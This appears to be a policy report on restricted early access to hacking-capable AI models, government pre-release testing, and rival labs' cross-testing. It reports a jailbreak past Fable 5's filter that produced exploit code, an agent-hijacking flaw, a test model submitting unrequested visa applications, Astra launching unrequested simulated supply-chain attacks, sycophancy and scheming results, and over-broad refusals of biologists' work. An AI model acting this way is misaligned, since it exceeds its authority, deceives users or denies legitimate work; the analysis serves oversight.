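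The cause was a report by researchers at Amazon, whose cloud division is a Glasswing partner. RANE (2026), a risk intelligence company, describes their method as a jailbreak that gave access to Mythos 5 and raised fears about China. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that the researchers got past a filter on Fable 5 and had it identify some software flaws, and in one case write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Both names refer to the same model, so the accounts disagree mainly about how much of its hacking ability the method released. Anthropic tested weaker models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7, and found that they could identify the same flaws. Every model it tried could also write the exploit code. If these results are right, the method gave users no abilities they lacked, but Anthropic was testing its own product.

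Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the method in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocked more harmless coding requests. On 26 June the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available worldwide again the next day. Anthropic was then still working with the government to restore its other partners' access to Mythos, so some of the defenders it had chosen temporarily had only the public version.

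In August Anthropic introduced a way to share the results of Mythos without letting people prompt it. Customers of Claude Security, the company's code-scanning tool, can have Mythos 5 check their own software for flaws and receive a list of findings with suggested repairs. Security companies could build the model into their products in a similar way. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the risk is much lower when users receive only a specific output, such as a patch. A list of unpatched flaws would still be valuable to an attacker, so the tool has to ensure that customers scan only code they own.

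The October revision then opened Mythos to individuals as well as organisations, and moved Glasswing members into Specialized Access. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes the newest version, which is again the same model as its public counterpart, Fable 5.2. Anthropic's scores also show how far the restriction has shifted from the model to the filters. On the CVE Rediscovery test, Opus 5.5, which anyone can use with filters on, scored 81.3% with its filters off, while the restricted Mythos 5.1 scored 78.3%. In April Anthropic withheld its best hacking model from the public entirely, but by autumn the public was using a model that could do better, with only the filters blocking access to its hacking ability.

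### GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon

OpenAI was already running a similar two-tier system. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported in June that OpenAI gave security researchers who passed its vetting a version of GPT-5.5 with fewer guardrails. Anti-Abuse (2026) describes OpenAI's Daybreak programme, which offered defenders a model named GPT-5.5-Cyber.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra four weeks after saying that it could not rule out the Critical level for the model. It concluded on 1 September that Astra was at that level, and on 3 September it began giving the model to a limited set of organisations. It said that paying ChatGPT users and API customers would get access over the following days. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests. OpenAI planned to widen access and offer less restrictive cyber safeguards through Daybreak.

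The public got a filtered Mythos-class model nine weeks after Glasswing began. OpenAI planned to release Astra to the public only days after the first organisations got it, so they gained little from early access. Defenders in Daybreak benefit mainly from a model that refuses less often. OpenAI seems to have made a separate version for them again, since Anthropic's comparison of hacking scores for Mythos 5.2 lists "GPT-6 Cyber" where other rows give Astra's result.

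Google also restricted initial access to Gemini 4 Argon when it announced the model on 30 September.

### How much time a head start buys

Suppose a developer offers partners access to a closed model on the day it announces the model, and comparable open models arrive four to seven months later, roughly the lag AISI measured for hacking. If the developer takes one or two months to review each partner and set up its access, partners have two to six months left to repair their systems.

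Partners won't finish every repair in that time. If they find flaws at a steady rate and each repair takes two months, they will still be working on the flaws they found in the last two months when the open model arrives. The table shows the share of flaws they would repair before then.

| Open model arrives after | Review and setup | Time left | Repairs take 2 weeks | Repairs take 2 months | Repairs take 4 months |
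|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2 months | 2 months | 75% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 months | 1 month | 3 months | 83% | 33% | 0% |
| 7 months | 2 months | 5 months | 90% | 60% | 20% |
| 7 months | 1 month | 6 months | 92% | 67% | 33% |

When repairs take two weeks, the head start is useful in every case, and a slow review does little harm. When they take two months, finishing the review a month sooner can raise the share of flaws repaired in time from none to a third. Later repairs still help, because attackers won't use every flaw on the first day.

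Anthropic reported in May that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, but such an average normally covers only patched flaws, and most were still waiting. Between 22 May and 2 November, maintainers patched 532 of the reported open-source flaws, or about 100 a month. At that rate they could patch about 200 in two months or 600 in six, while 4,458 were waiting. More time is therefore of limited use unless more people can write patches.

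Companies that repair their own code can work much faster. In the first three weeks of Claude Security, its customers used the publicly available Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws. Anthropic attributes this speed largely to their not having to coordinate with volunteers. Even then, a patch protects only those who install it, and publishing it can help attackers target everyone else. GLM-5.3, for example, built attacks from Firefox's published fixes. Three security organisations wrote in a joint report, cited by CyberScoop, that defenders were "likely to be overwhelmed" in the near term by attackers using AI.

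Organisations that join late also get less time before an open model with similar abilities appears. The 150 that Anthropic admitted on 2 June started eight weeks after the first partners. If such a model had appeared four months after the April launch, they would have had just over two months, minus the time they spent on setup. Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months of June.

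### The "Glasswing Standard" and the objections to selective access

The online essay *Proposal: The Glasswing Standard* suggests making this kind of early access routine for every major developer. In the first phase, developers and the government would agree on a standard group of organisations that get each new model first. Each organisation would report regularly on whether it thought the model was safe to release. The reports would be advisory, but they would create a public record of which organisations judge models well. In a second phase, governments could add formal approval, perhaps by requiring a large majority of the group to agree, or by waiting until the model stops finding many new flaws.

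The author suggests two or three months of exclusive access, a delay he or she considers short enough that developers would have little reason to oppose it. Under the proposal, Glasswing partners, who mostly used the model to repair their own systems, would judge whether others should have it. They may not be neutral. A security company that sells work done with a restricted model earns less from it once competitors have the same model, so it has a reason to report that release would be premature. A company that wants the model in its consumer products has a reason to favor release. The author wants members with a stake in both security and economic growth, and public track records would help expose any member that always votes for its own interests.

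A commenter on the essay objects that early access concentrates power. The commenter argues that developers will in practice trust organisations that are already powerful or that powerful ones vouch for, and that access will make these organisations more powerful still. The author replies that a few months is no great advantage, that the developer can see what partners do with the model, and that different groups could take turns. The commenter answers that these groups would all be similar, and that a few months is a large part of the time before the next model replaces this one. The commenter accepts that the concern is smaller if the public eventually gets everything the partners had. The public version of Fable, however, came with permanent filters.

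Axios found signs of this power in June. Organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview, and developers were helping to decide which defenders could use the best tools. Large companies had an advantage in April, when they made up most of the named partners. In Anthropic's defence, it chose companies whose software is widely used, so a small firm benefits when Microsoft or Apple repairs the operating system it runs. But the small firm also has its own website and settings to protect, and nobody in the programme was checking those.

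By October the complaint about small defenders was weaker. An independent researcher on a paid plan could apply for Defense Access with a photo ID and expect an answer in about two days. Access for offensive testing is still hard to get. Individuals can't apply for Red Team Access, and a small firm without a recognised accreditation needs a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers and evidence of recent work. These requirements exclude some skilled people who learned outside the profession.

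The same commenter points out that checks may also deter defenders more than attackers, because attackers specialise in getting round restrictions, while defenders have other work to do and may not bother to apply. The author answers that a developer can watch a few dozen organisations much more easily than the entire public, and that governments have long relied on security clearances. The commenter notes that clearances involve far more intrusive investigation of each person. Anthropic goes a little way towards this by requiring background checks for Red Team and Specialized Access, but the employer only has to attest that it does them.

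Researchers outside cybersecurity also lost access. At launch, Fable 5 passed most questions about biology and chemistry to Opus 4.8, so a biologist with no interest in weapons had to use the weaker model or join a small trusted group. Anthropic acknowledged that these filters were too broad and promised to narrow them. Releasing a model sooner with broad filters helps most users, but much of the burden falls on a few professions.

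Selective access can also be good advertising. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, called the programme "a fantastic PR move" and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. His main objection was that Anthropic withheld the details and asked people to trust it. Axios noted that selective access lets developers earn money from their most dangerous models while they consider going public.

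Anthropic has a good reason for some of the secrecy, because publishing an unpatched flaw would help attackers. It publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of each finding so that when it reveals the details later, outsiders can check that it hasn't changed them. The fingerprints don't show whether the findings matter or whether another model could have made them. Mozilla's repairs are real even if Anthropic gained from the publicity, and AISI's tests independently confirmed that Mythos Preview was unusually good at long attacks. The counts of serious flaws are more doubtful, because reviewers and maintainers have often lowered Claude's severity ratings.

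### Leaks, theft and distillation

Details of Mythos leaked before its launch, but the leak gave no access to the model. According to Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*, human error and a badly configured publishing system exposed a draft blog post that warned of the model's hacking ability.

Access could leak through a partner if an employee misused an account or a criminal stole one, and the risk grows with the number of partners. If each organisation had an independent 1% chance per year of losing control of an account, the chance of at least one loss in a year would be about 39% with 50 organisations and 87% with 200. Anthropic therefore sets security requirements for its partners. Organisations in Red Team and Specialized Access must use company-controlled devices and phishing-resistant login methods. From 15 December 2026, participants in Defense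 Access must also use phishing-resistant login methods, and they can no longer use long-lived access keys, which a thief could use for months.

Anthropic can close a stolen account, but it could do nothing about stolen weights. The theft might stay secret, and defenders would then keep planning around a head start they had already lost. Partners in a hosted programme never receive the weights, so adding partners does not in itself create more copies to steal. Running the model on several companies' cloud platforms may create more copies, and the developer then depends on each company's security.

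A company can distill a model from its answers alone, without stealing the weights. Anthropic's classifiers screen for large-scale attempts to distill Fable and pass suspicious requests to Opus 4.8. Keeping data for 30 days also helps reveal patterns across thousands of requests from related accounts, even if each request may look innocent. If the filters worked, the copying company would learn little about hacking from Fable, because the weaker model would answer requests on that subject. The company could still copy much of Fable's general programming skill, add its own hacking exercises, and publish the result as open weights. Partners would then have less time for repairs than the usual lag between closed and open models suggests.

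## How governments test models before release

Some developers let a government test a new model before any partner or customer can use it. Officials want time to protect their own systems from attackers who may soon have a similar model. They may also know things about real attacks that a company's safety staff don't. In the United States and Britain, testing is voluntary, and companies can release a model without a passing result.

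### The procedure in Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026, eight weeks after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. Section 3 gave the Treasury, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA) 60 days to set up a testing procedure. The NSA gathers foreign intelligence and protects the government's most sensitive systems. The three agencies led the work but had to consult NIST, which runs the US testing centre.

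The agencies must first build a classified benchmark of hacking ability and decide how capable a model has to be to count as a "covered frontier model". Keeping the benchmark secret prevents developers from training models on its questions. But secrecy also means that developers can't tell in advance whether their next model will be covered, and outsiders can't tell whether the threshold is close to OpenAI's Critical level or far below it. The agencies may share their assessments with developers and researchers where they think it appropriate.

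A developer can ask the government whether a model is covered, even during development. The NSA director decides after consulting the National Cyber Director (the President's cybersecurity adviser), the White House science adviser, the head of CISA and others. The order doesn't specify who runs the tests at this stage or how much access the testers get, although officials can hardly classify a model without testing it.

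If the model is covered, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release it to other trusted partners. The agencies must protect the developer's secrets, including against misuse by insiders. The developer and the government can also choose the partners together to make critical infrastructure more secure. Another part of the order requires CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. The 11 partners that Anthropic named for Project Glasswing in April were all larger than these organizations.

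The 30-day period ends when partners get the model, so the government may have it for much longer before the public does. If the public version follows nine weeks after the partners' version, as Fable 5 followed Claude Mythos Preview, officials could have 93 days with the model before the public release. With a one-week gap, closer to what OpenAI planned for GPT-6 Astra, that would be 37 days.

A May draft of the order allowed 90 days. Thirty days is enough for automated hacking tests, which can run around the clock, but would be too short for a laboratory trial like the one with novices that ran from June to August 2025.

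Section 3 sets no pass mark and doesn't specify what should happen if a model turns out to be very dangerous. The agencies get time to repair their own systems and a say in who gets access next, but the developer still decides on the release.

The section's last clause bars officials from treating the section as authority for compulsory licensing, preclearance or permits. But the clause leaves the government's powers under other laws intact, so it protects developers less than it seems to. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic cut off foreign users of Mythos 5 and Fable 5.

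### What officials have disclosed about the framework

The agencies met their deadline of 1 August. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that officials would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. According to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, a White House official confirmed on 3 August that the framework was final and that industry partners would meet the next day to discuss it.

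Much of what outsiders know comes from people familiar with that meeting. *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* (The Straits Times) reports that, according to these sources, the government would not test open-weight models under the framework, including those from Chinese companies. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) also reports the exemption. The reported exemption covers American open-weight models too, so an American company could publish the weights of a new model without being expected to put it through the review.

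There are practical reasons for this. A Chinese developer is unlikely to hand an unreleased model to the NSA, and a review that covered only American open models would put those models at a disadvantage. The National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, said at the time that the administration wanted to support American open-source AI. Officials can also test any open model once its weights are public, as the British and American testing bodies did with Kimi K3.

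But by then the result can't affect the decision to publish. The exemption also looks weaker over time. Open models lag by roughly four to seven months at hacking, so if the classified threshold stays where it is, they may reach the level of the first covered models within about that time. The framework would not require anyone to examine them before release.

CBS News reported on 10 September that the framework was still unpublished and that companies did not have to disclose whether they took part or what the tests found. Outsiders know that OpenAI submitted Astra because its chief executive, Sam Altman, said so. Astra went to its first outside organisations on 3 September, so a full 30-day review would have had to start on 4 August. That was the day of the White House meeting and two days before OpenAI's own tests led it to apply stricter controls. The government may well have had less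 than 30 days with the model under the new framework.

*A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that a coalition from the left and the right wanted the White House to publish the framework, and that officials had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. Large companies have therefore seen the rules before smaller competitors that may want to follow them. Even if the test questions have to stay secret, the government could publish the procedure, its deadlines and the protections for developers' data.

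Semafor's *View* defends the secrecy. It argues that nobody yet knows how to certify a model as safe, so the framework's real purpose is to give the government a head start on new hacking abilities, which could be useful for both attack and defence. This is a plausible reason to keep the findings private, but it also means that the public shouldn't take the review as evidence that a model is safe.

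Officials had disclosed little more by the autumn. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), a 9 October proposal to improve the order, still described the benchmark and the choice of partners as internal to government agencies. On 3 December, officials met six companies and discussed the separate White House Accord on internal controls, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

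### The US centre and its agreements

In August 2024, long before the order, the American government's centre at NIST signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their major new models before and after public release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the agreements did not require anyone to publish test results and did not cover all the leading developers.

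The centre's staff used this access partly to measure dangerous abilities, sometimes together with their British colleagues. In December 2024 the two institutes published a joint test of OpenAI's o1, in which the American team gave the model 40 public hacking challenges. It solved 45% of them, compared with 35% for the best earlier model in the comparison. The difference was four challenges, which is weak evidence of a real advance.

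They also looked for weaknesses in the product. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that the centre's staff had found two unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that can operate a computer. An attacker who combined these flaws with a way of hijacking the agent's instructions could take over a user's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. This kind of testing can make a hosted model safer without requiring a decision about whether to release it, which is one reason companies have been willing to take part.

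The centre has since become less stable. According to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, it hired a director in April 2026, and the administration fired him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since. In October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to a report by The Information relayed by Reuters. Two former officials told AP that by November the administration had asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office.

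Critics worry that the White House could tone down the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Others think working closer to the President could bring the centre more influence and money. Both could happen, and since the centre has stopped publishing its research, outsiders would be unlikely to notice altered findings.

The centre's tests have not always guided the government's decisions, either. According to *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026), a memo for the think tank Third Way, the officials who heard about the Fable 5 jailbreak in June, and whose concern led to the export order, had not taken part in the model's earlier safety evaluations.

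### What developers tell the government before and during training

For a short time, American developers of powerful models had to tell the government about planned training, the results of their safety tests and how they protected the weights. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, imposed this requirement under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government demand information from industry. The requirement applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. The first reports were due in early 2024 (Boak, 2024, *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*).

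In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed making the reports quarterly and having them cover training planned for the next six months. It never finalized the proposal, and Trump rescinded Biden's order on his first day back in office, 20 January 2025.

With early notice, officials would know how many powerful models were on the way and when to have testers ready. Executive Order 14409 doesn't require early notice. A developer may approach the government about a model in development, but it may also wait until training is finished.

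The government has since asked for information about what goes wrong during training. The October guidance from NIST, the NSA and CISA lists ten practices, including notifying the government of an incident and confirming that agents are contained before they resume work, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

These practices were voluntary, but on 9 October the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials, declared that AI companies must report incidents immediately and repair the harm, and that this was "not optional". Anthropic had just disclosed that its models had misused government systems. A model in testing had submitted 20 visa applications through the State Department's public website, none of which the department processed. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026)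 notes that the White House statement did not make clear how officials would enforce the requirement or what the penalties would be.

An incident report can also come months after the incident. The first visa application dated from May, Anthropic discovered the incidents in late September, and the State Department heard about them in October. In the meantime, the company released several models, and officials did not know that one of its models had behaved this way.

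### How the UK institute gets and tests models

The UK AI Security Institute also relies on voluntary access, and it has good relations with the main American developers. AP puts the budget of its American counterpart at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's.

What the institute can learn depends on which version of a model it gets. Testers need refusals and filters disabled to measure a model's abilities, but they need the filters on to measure its safeguards, and it helps to know how the filters work. In its September 2025 account, OpenAI described giving the institute versions of its models with some protections removed, along with the reasoning of the system that monitors for biological misuse. With this access, the British testers sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses. An attacker would not have had the same information, so the results are better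 evidence of where the safeguards were weak than of how quickly an outsider would have found the weaknesses.

The institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release in September 2026, with the company's cyber classifiers switched off. It examined, among other things, whether the model would attack systems outside its assigned task. In a fully simulated environment, Astra completed a supply-chain attack that nobody had asked for in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). Such an attack reaches its target through software or a supplier that the target trusts.

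The gap is probably not due to chance. Both percentages would fit 48 runs per model, with 14 attacks by Astra and 3 by Sol. If the two models were equally likely to attack, a gap that large would occur less than 1% of the time.

OpenAI's own simulated hacking exercise had produced the opposite result, with Sol often trying to attack the surrounding system and Astra never doing so. The two exercises involved different tasks and different opportunities to misbehave, so both results could be correct. But anyone who had read only OpenAI's result would have expected Astra to be the safer model in the British test too. The disagreement is a strong reason to have a second tester that designs its own scenarios.

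The 29.2% rate is most relevant to people who use Astra without filters, such as OpenAI's own staff and some vetted security teams, and to anyone who might steal the weights. The public version runs with filters, so the rate isn't an estimate of how often ordinary users will see such an attack.

### The dispute over British access

In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give their newest models to the British institute until the US government had tested them. The request came from the National Cyber Director's office, according to a Politico report summarised in Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. A senior official said Washington wanted to make sure American systems were secure before its partners got the models, and that it had applied the same policy to every new frontier model.

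Anthropic had not given the institute Claude Mythos 5.1. The company said the model was available only to a set of US organisations, and that it was coordinating with the US government to widen access to partners at home and abroad. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time in a month. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged the lack of access in a letter to a parliamentary committee, but pointed out that his staff had tested Astra before its release.

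The request follows the executive order, which gives the US government a covered model before any other trusted partner. This makes some sense if the main concern is that a model could leak or that a foreign government could use it. But Britain is one of America's closest intelligence partners, and its institute had already handled many unreleased models. The delay would also have been a disadvantage for the United States, because the institute is larger than the American centre and still publishes its results.

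A delay matters more the sooner the public gets the model. If the institute has to wait until the partner release, and the public release follows within days, it has almost no time to find problems the developer could fix before launch. With a nine-week gap, it could still do most of its testing.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the US administration had reversed the request within weeks of making it, and that American developers could again give Britain early access without getting into trouble with the White House. Reuters said in *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models* that spokespeople for Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to its questions. The report mentions no requirement that companies resume sharing, and the administration could make the same request about the next model.

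### Weaknesses in the American review

The NSA director helps set the standard for a covered model and then decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, objects that no outsider can catch mistakes. If the agencies set the threshold too high, for example, they would find few covered models and might conclude there was little to worry about.

The federation proposes adding independent assessors from federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. These centres already have secure buildings and staff with the right skills. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from AI developers. The government would still make the final decision. An extra assessor would take up some of the 30 days, but the federation thinks the delay is manageable. But the centres are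 less independent of the government. The proposal relies on the Defense Department to choose them, and the NSA belongs to the same department.

The government has also not published any criteria for trusted partners, so a regional hospital network, for example, can't find out whether it would qualify. Anthropic, by contrast, publishes its requirements, user limits and target waiting times. The federation wants NIST to write government criteria based on what an organisation does.

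This matters more if officials are choosing the partners themselves. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Under the order, developers and officials are supposed to choose the partners together.

The threshold covers only hacking. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would not be a covered frontier model, and the framework would not ask its developer for early access. The US centre can test for such risks, and it has a chemistry benchmark, DualChem, with Scale AI. FedScoop reports that models were no more likely to refuse questions with high risk and low benefit than other questions. Such a result is relevant to release decisions, but it has no bearing on whether the NSA director designates the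 model.

The government also wants to use the models it reviews. Three days after the order, Trump instructed the national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff. An agency that wants to use a model has a reason to see it finished quickly. One that collects software flaws for spying also has a reason to keep some of the flaws the model finds secret. The order tries to balance these incentives by creating a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, where agencies and companies are meant to check flaws and coordinate repairs. But the order relies on existing budgets, and the Treasury had not specifically requested 2027 funding for the clearinghouse, according to the Congressional Research Service.

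The testing centre is also short of money. Sexton puts its budget at $15 million, while AP reports $10 million. He considers even the higher figure too little for systematic tests and wants Congress to provide at least $100 million a year.

A larger budget would not help if a developer withheld its model from testers. The Congressional Research Service warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part, if the criteria for covered models are too narrow or if the review is too short to find the risks. Companies that take part may face awkward questions about their training data and test results. Storing their secrets together on government systems would also make those systems a more attractive target for spies.

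### Mandatory or voluntary review

Sexton argues that the United States should review frontier models before release, as it does cars, medicines and nuclear technology, and keep those that fail off the market. He thinks the government already has a veto in practice and uses it unpredictably. Fable 5 became unavailable worldwide after one company reported a jailbreak, but officials placed no such controls on GPT-5.5, which he considers similarly capable. When officials lifted the controls on Fable 5, they did not explain what had made it safe. Nobody could use published criteria to show that politics had played no part.

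He offers two ways to run a mandatory review. The US centre could decide. It would have easy access to classified information, but agencies can be slow and a President could interfere. Or the government could license private auditors, called independent verification organisations. They might be quicker and harder for politicians to influence, but the developers would pay them, which would give them a reason to be lenient.

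The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in July, would require an auditor that finds an imminent catastrophic risk to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model. Sexton points out that even this bill doesn't require anyone to decide, before release, whether to block a model. That gap matters most for open weights, because an emergency suspension can work for hosted access, but the Secretary would have to act on open weights before they were published.

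In August, Cairncross argued for voluntary review, saying that regulation would strangle innovation and be out of date 48 hours after officials finished writing it, according to The Straits Times. The 48 hours are an exaggeration, but speed is a problem. Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June and Mythos 5.1 by September, so a three-month review would barely finish before the next model was ready.

The tests are also immature. A crash test shows whether a car protects the dummy, but a low score on a hacking test may mean only that the testers didn't try hard enough. Legally requiring developers to pass such a test could give the public false confidence and encourage developers to optimise for the test. Developers may also be more open with testers who can't punish them. OpenAI might have hesitated to give the British institute versions of its models without protections if every weakness could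 have delayed a launch.

That argument depends on companies trusting that a voluntary test will stay voluntary, and the export order has damaged that trust. A developer that submits a model now has to consider that a bad result could reach officials who can shut it down. Voluntary review also fails in the case that worries people most, when a company in a hurry disagrees with the testers and releases the model anyway. A mandatory review could start by requiring only something narrow, such as early access for testers and a written reply to their findings, and postpone the power to block a release until the tests are better. Sexton's proposal goes further. The European Union and a few American states already have some legal powers over developers.

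### Testing in China

China requires checks before launch, but they mostly concern the content of a model's output. Since August 2023, companies have had to carry out a security assessment and register with the authorities before offering the Chinese public generative AI services that could influence public opinion. Under a 2024 technical standard, testers check the model for 31 risks, including political content, discrimination and breaches of privacy. The model must refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it shouldn't answer and no more than 5% of a set it should answer.

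A model could pass these tests and still be very good at hacking. The rules also apply to services, so they affect DeepSeek's website more directly than the weights the company posts abroad.

The nearest Chinese equivalent to the British and American institutes is the China AI Safety and Development Association, which a group of research institutions launched in early 2025. It represents China in exchanges with foreign institutes. There is no public evidence that it regularly tests companies' unreleased models for dangerous abilities, or that a state body does so under an arrangement like the American one. The authorities may well see models in private, since they have ample power to request access from Chinese companies. The companies themselves and groups such as Concordia AI run the known tests for severe risks. Under DeepSeek's policy, the company's own ethics committee decides whether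 to publish weights.

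## How rival labs share models, findings and warnings

Apart from a model's own developer, the people best able to test it often work for competitors, because they build similar systems and know how those systems fail. But their employers would gain if the model's release were delayed. A developer can give a rival access to a model, test results, warnings about threats or weaknesses, and a say in whether to release the model. There are public examples of developers sharing access, results and warnings, though some are limited. There is no public evidence that any leading developer has given a rival a vote or a veto. Developers' published policies leave release decisions to their own executives or committees.

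### Access to a rival's models

Any lab can use a competitor's public model as a paying customer, within the terms of service. This access is enough to run a benchmark, but filters will block many tests of dangerous behaviour unless the provider agrees to relax them.

At least one peer lab has had access to a restricted model. As a named partner in Project Glasswing, Google could use Claude Mythos Preview. So could Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia, which also train their own models. Anthropic's release decision did not depend on these companies' approval. OpenAI was not a named partner, though Anthropic didn't name the other 40 or so organisations with access.

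Amazon researchers reported a way past one of Fable 5's filters, which prompted the export order behind the model's shutdown. A company can therefore affect another's release without having a vote on it. Amazon had little reason to want the shutdown, since it is a major investor in Anthropic and sells access to its models. A company that only competes with Anthropic could have made the same report and profited from the shutdown.

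### The cross-testing exercise of 2025

The best-documented exchange between rivals took place in June and early July 2025, when Anthropic and OpenAI ran their own safety tests on each other's models. Both published their results on 27 August. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's tests of GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each company also ran its tests on its own models for comparison.

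Each lab tested the other's models through the public API, without needing the weights. Both labs relaxed some of the safety filters that run outside the model but left the models' trained refusals in place. The tests therefore showed how the models themselves behaved, with weaker external safeguards than a ChatGPT user would have had.

The labs focused mainly on how the models tended to behave, and less on whether they had dangerous abilities. Anthropic had an agent built on Claude hold long conversations with each model, inventing a user and a situation and gradually raising the stakes. Claude then scored the transcripts, and staff reviewed some of them. None of the models was "egregiously misaligned", but GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often gave detailed help with clearly harmful requests, including some about bombs and terrorist attacks, when their instructions encouraged them to be permissive.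 A simple request was usually enough. OpenAI's o3 was much more cautious, and Anthropic judged it and o4-mini to be at least as well aligned as its own models overall. Every model except o3 struggled to some degree with sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user. In the worst cases, models came to encourage simulated users who seemed to have delusions.

OpenAI's results for Claude were just as mixed. The Claude models followed a developer's instructions well when a user tried to override them, but o3 and o4-mini resisted jailbreaks better. In one jailbreak test, the gap with o3 disappeared once OpenAI corrected its automatic grader's errors. On factual questions designed to provoke false answers, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the time, while OpenAI's reasoning models refused less often but made up more answers. In tests of scheming, o3 and Sonnet 4 had the lowest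 rates.

Both companies published results that favoured the competitor, which makes the reports more credible than marketing, but neither report supports an exact ranking. Anthropic had Claude grade Claude, which could favour Claude, although it hid the models' identities from the grader where it could. The agent started from 250 scenarios that Anthropic called a fairly arbitrary set, so the absolute scores mean little. Some of OpenAI's prompts were biased against its own models, because its testers had developed them by attacking those models and then replayed them to Claude. Anthropic also couldn't use tests that require access to a model's private reasoning, and it left out o3-pro because its tools didn't work well with that model.

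The exercise's main limitation as a release gate was its timing. All six models were already on sale, so no result could have delayed their launch. OpenAI released GPT-5 after the testing but before the reports were published, and Anthropic never tested it in the exercise. The companies exchanged results before publishing, but only to reduce the risk of serious misunderstandings.

OpenAI concluded that the tests were fairly easy to run and that more standardized tools would make future rounds easier still. It is unclear whether the two companies held another round in 2026. A round held before a launch, with filters relaxed, could give the developer a rival's findings in time to act on them.

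### Warnings through the Frontier Model Forum

This kind of test takes weeks to arrange, but a warning about a new jailbreak is only useful if it arrives quickly. In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry association, signed an agreement to share information about weaknesses in their models, threats such as attempts to gain unauthorised access, and new abilities that could cause large-scale harm. The agreement gives them a standing channel, so a lab doesn't have to negotiate terms for each urgent report.

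Little is public about what passes through the channel, and outsiders can't tell how often it carries warnings. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) asks the member labs, which include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, to use the channel heavily and to publish how much they use it.

The Frontier Model Forum has also published advice, separate from the agreement, on how widely to share the details of biological tests. Its *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* sets out three tiers, based on discussions among experts and member companies. The table shows how a developer might apply them to a test of whether a model can help a beginner with laboratory work.

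| Tier | Who receives the information | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1: Public | Anyone | The research question, the overall score, and a sample question with the name of the virus removed |
| 2: Trusted networks | Government agencies, trusted researchers, other AI developers and some suppliers | A full description of the feared attack, including who might attempt it and where the model would help |
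| 3: Private | The model's developer and, where appropriate, government agencies | The exact prompt that makes a particular model give dangerous instructions |

The results can change the tier. For instance, a report should normally name the models tested, but the developer may withhold a name if it would point attackers to an especially vulnerable model. Some experts think a developer should disclose more when it claims that a model *lacks* a dangerous ability, because outsiders need to check the claim. A developer makes such a claim when it publishes weights on the basis of low scores.

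Rivals are in Tier 2, so they can learn how a competitor tests for a danger and that some model has a weakness. They will not normally learn which model has it or how to exploit it until the developer has fixed the problem or a set period, such as 12 months, has passed. This delay makes sense for a flaw in one company's product, but it works badly for a jailbreak that also defeats other companies' models, since those companies would be exposed while they waited. The Frontier Model Forum allows private disclosure to anyone who needs the information to make a decision, and a developer could read that to include an affected rival.

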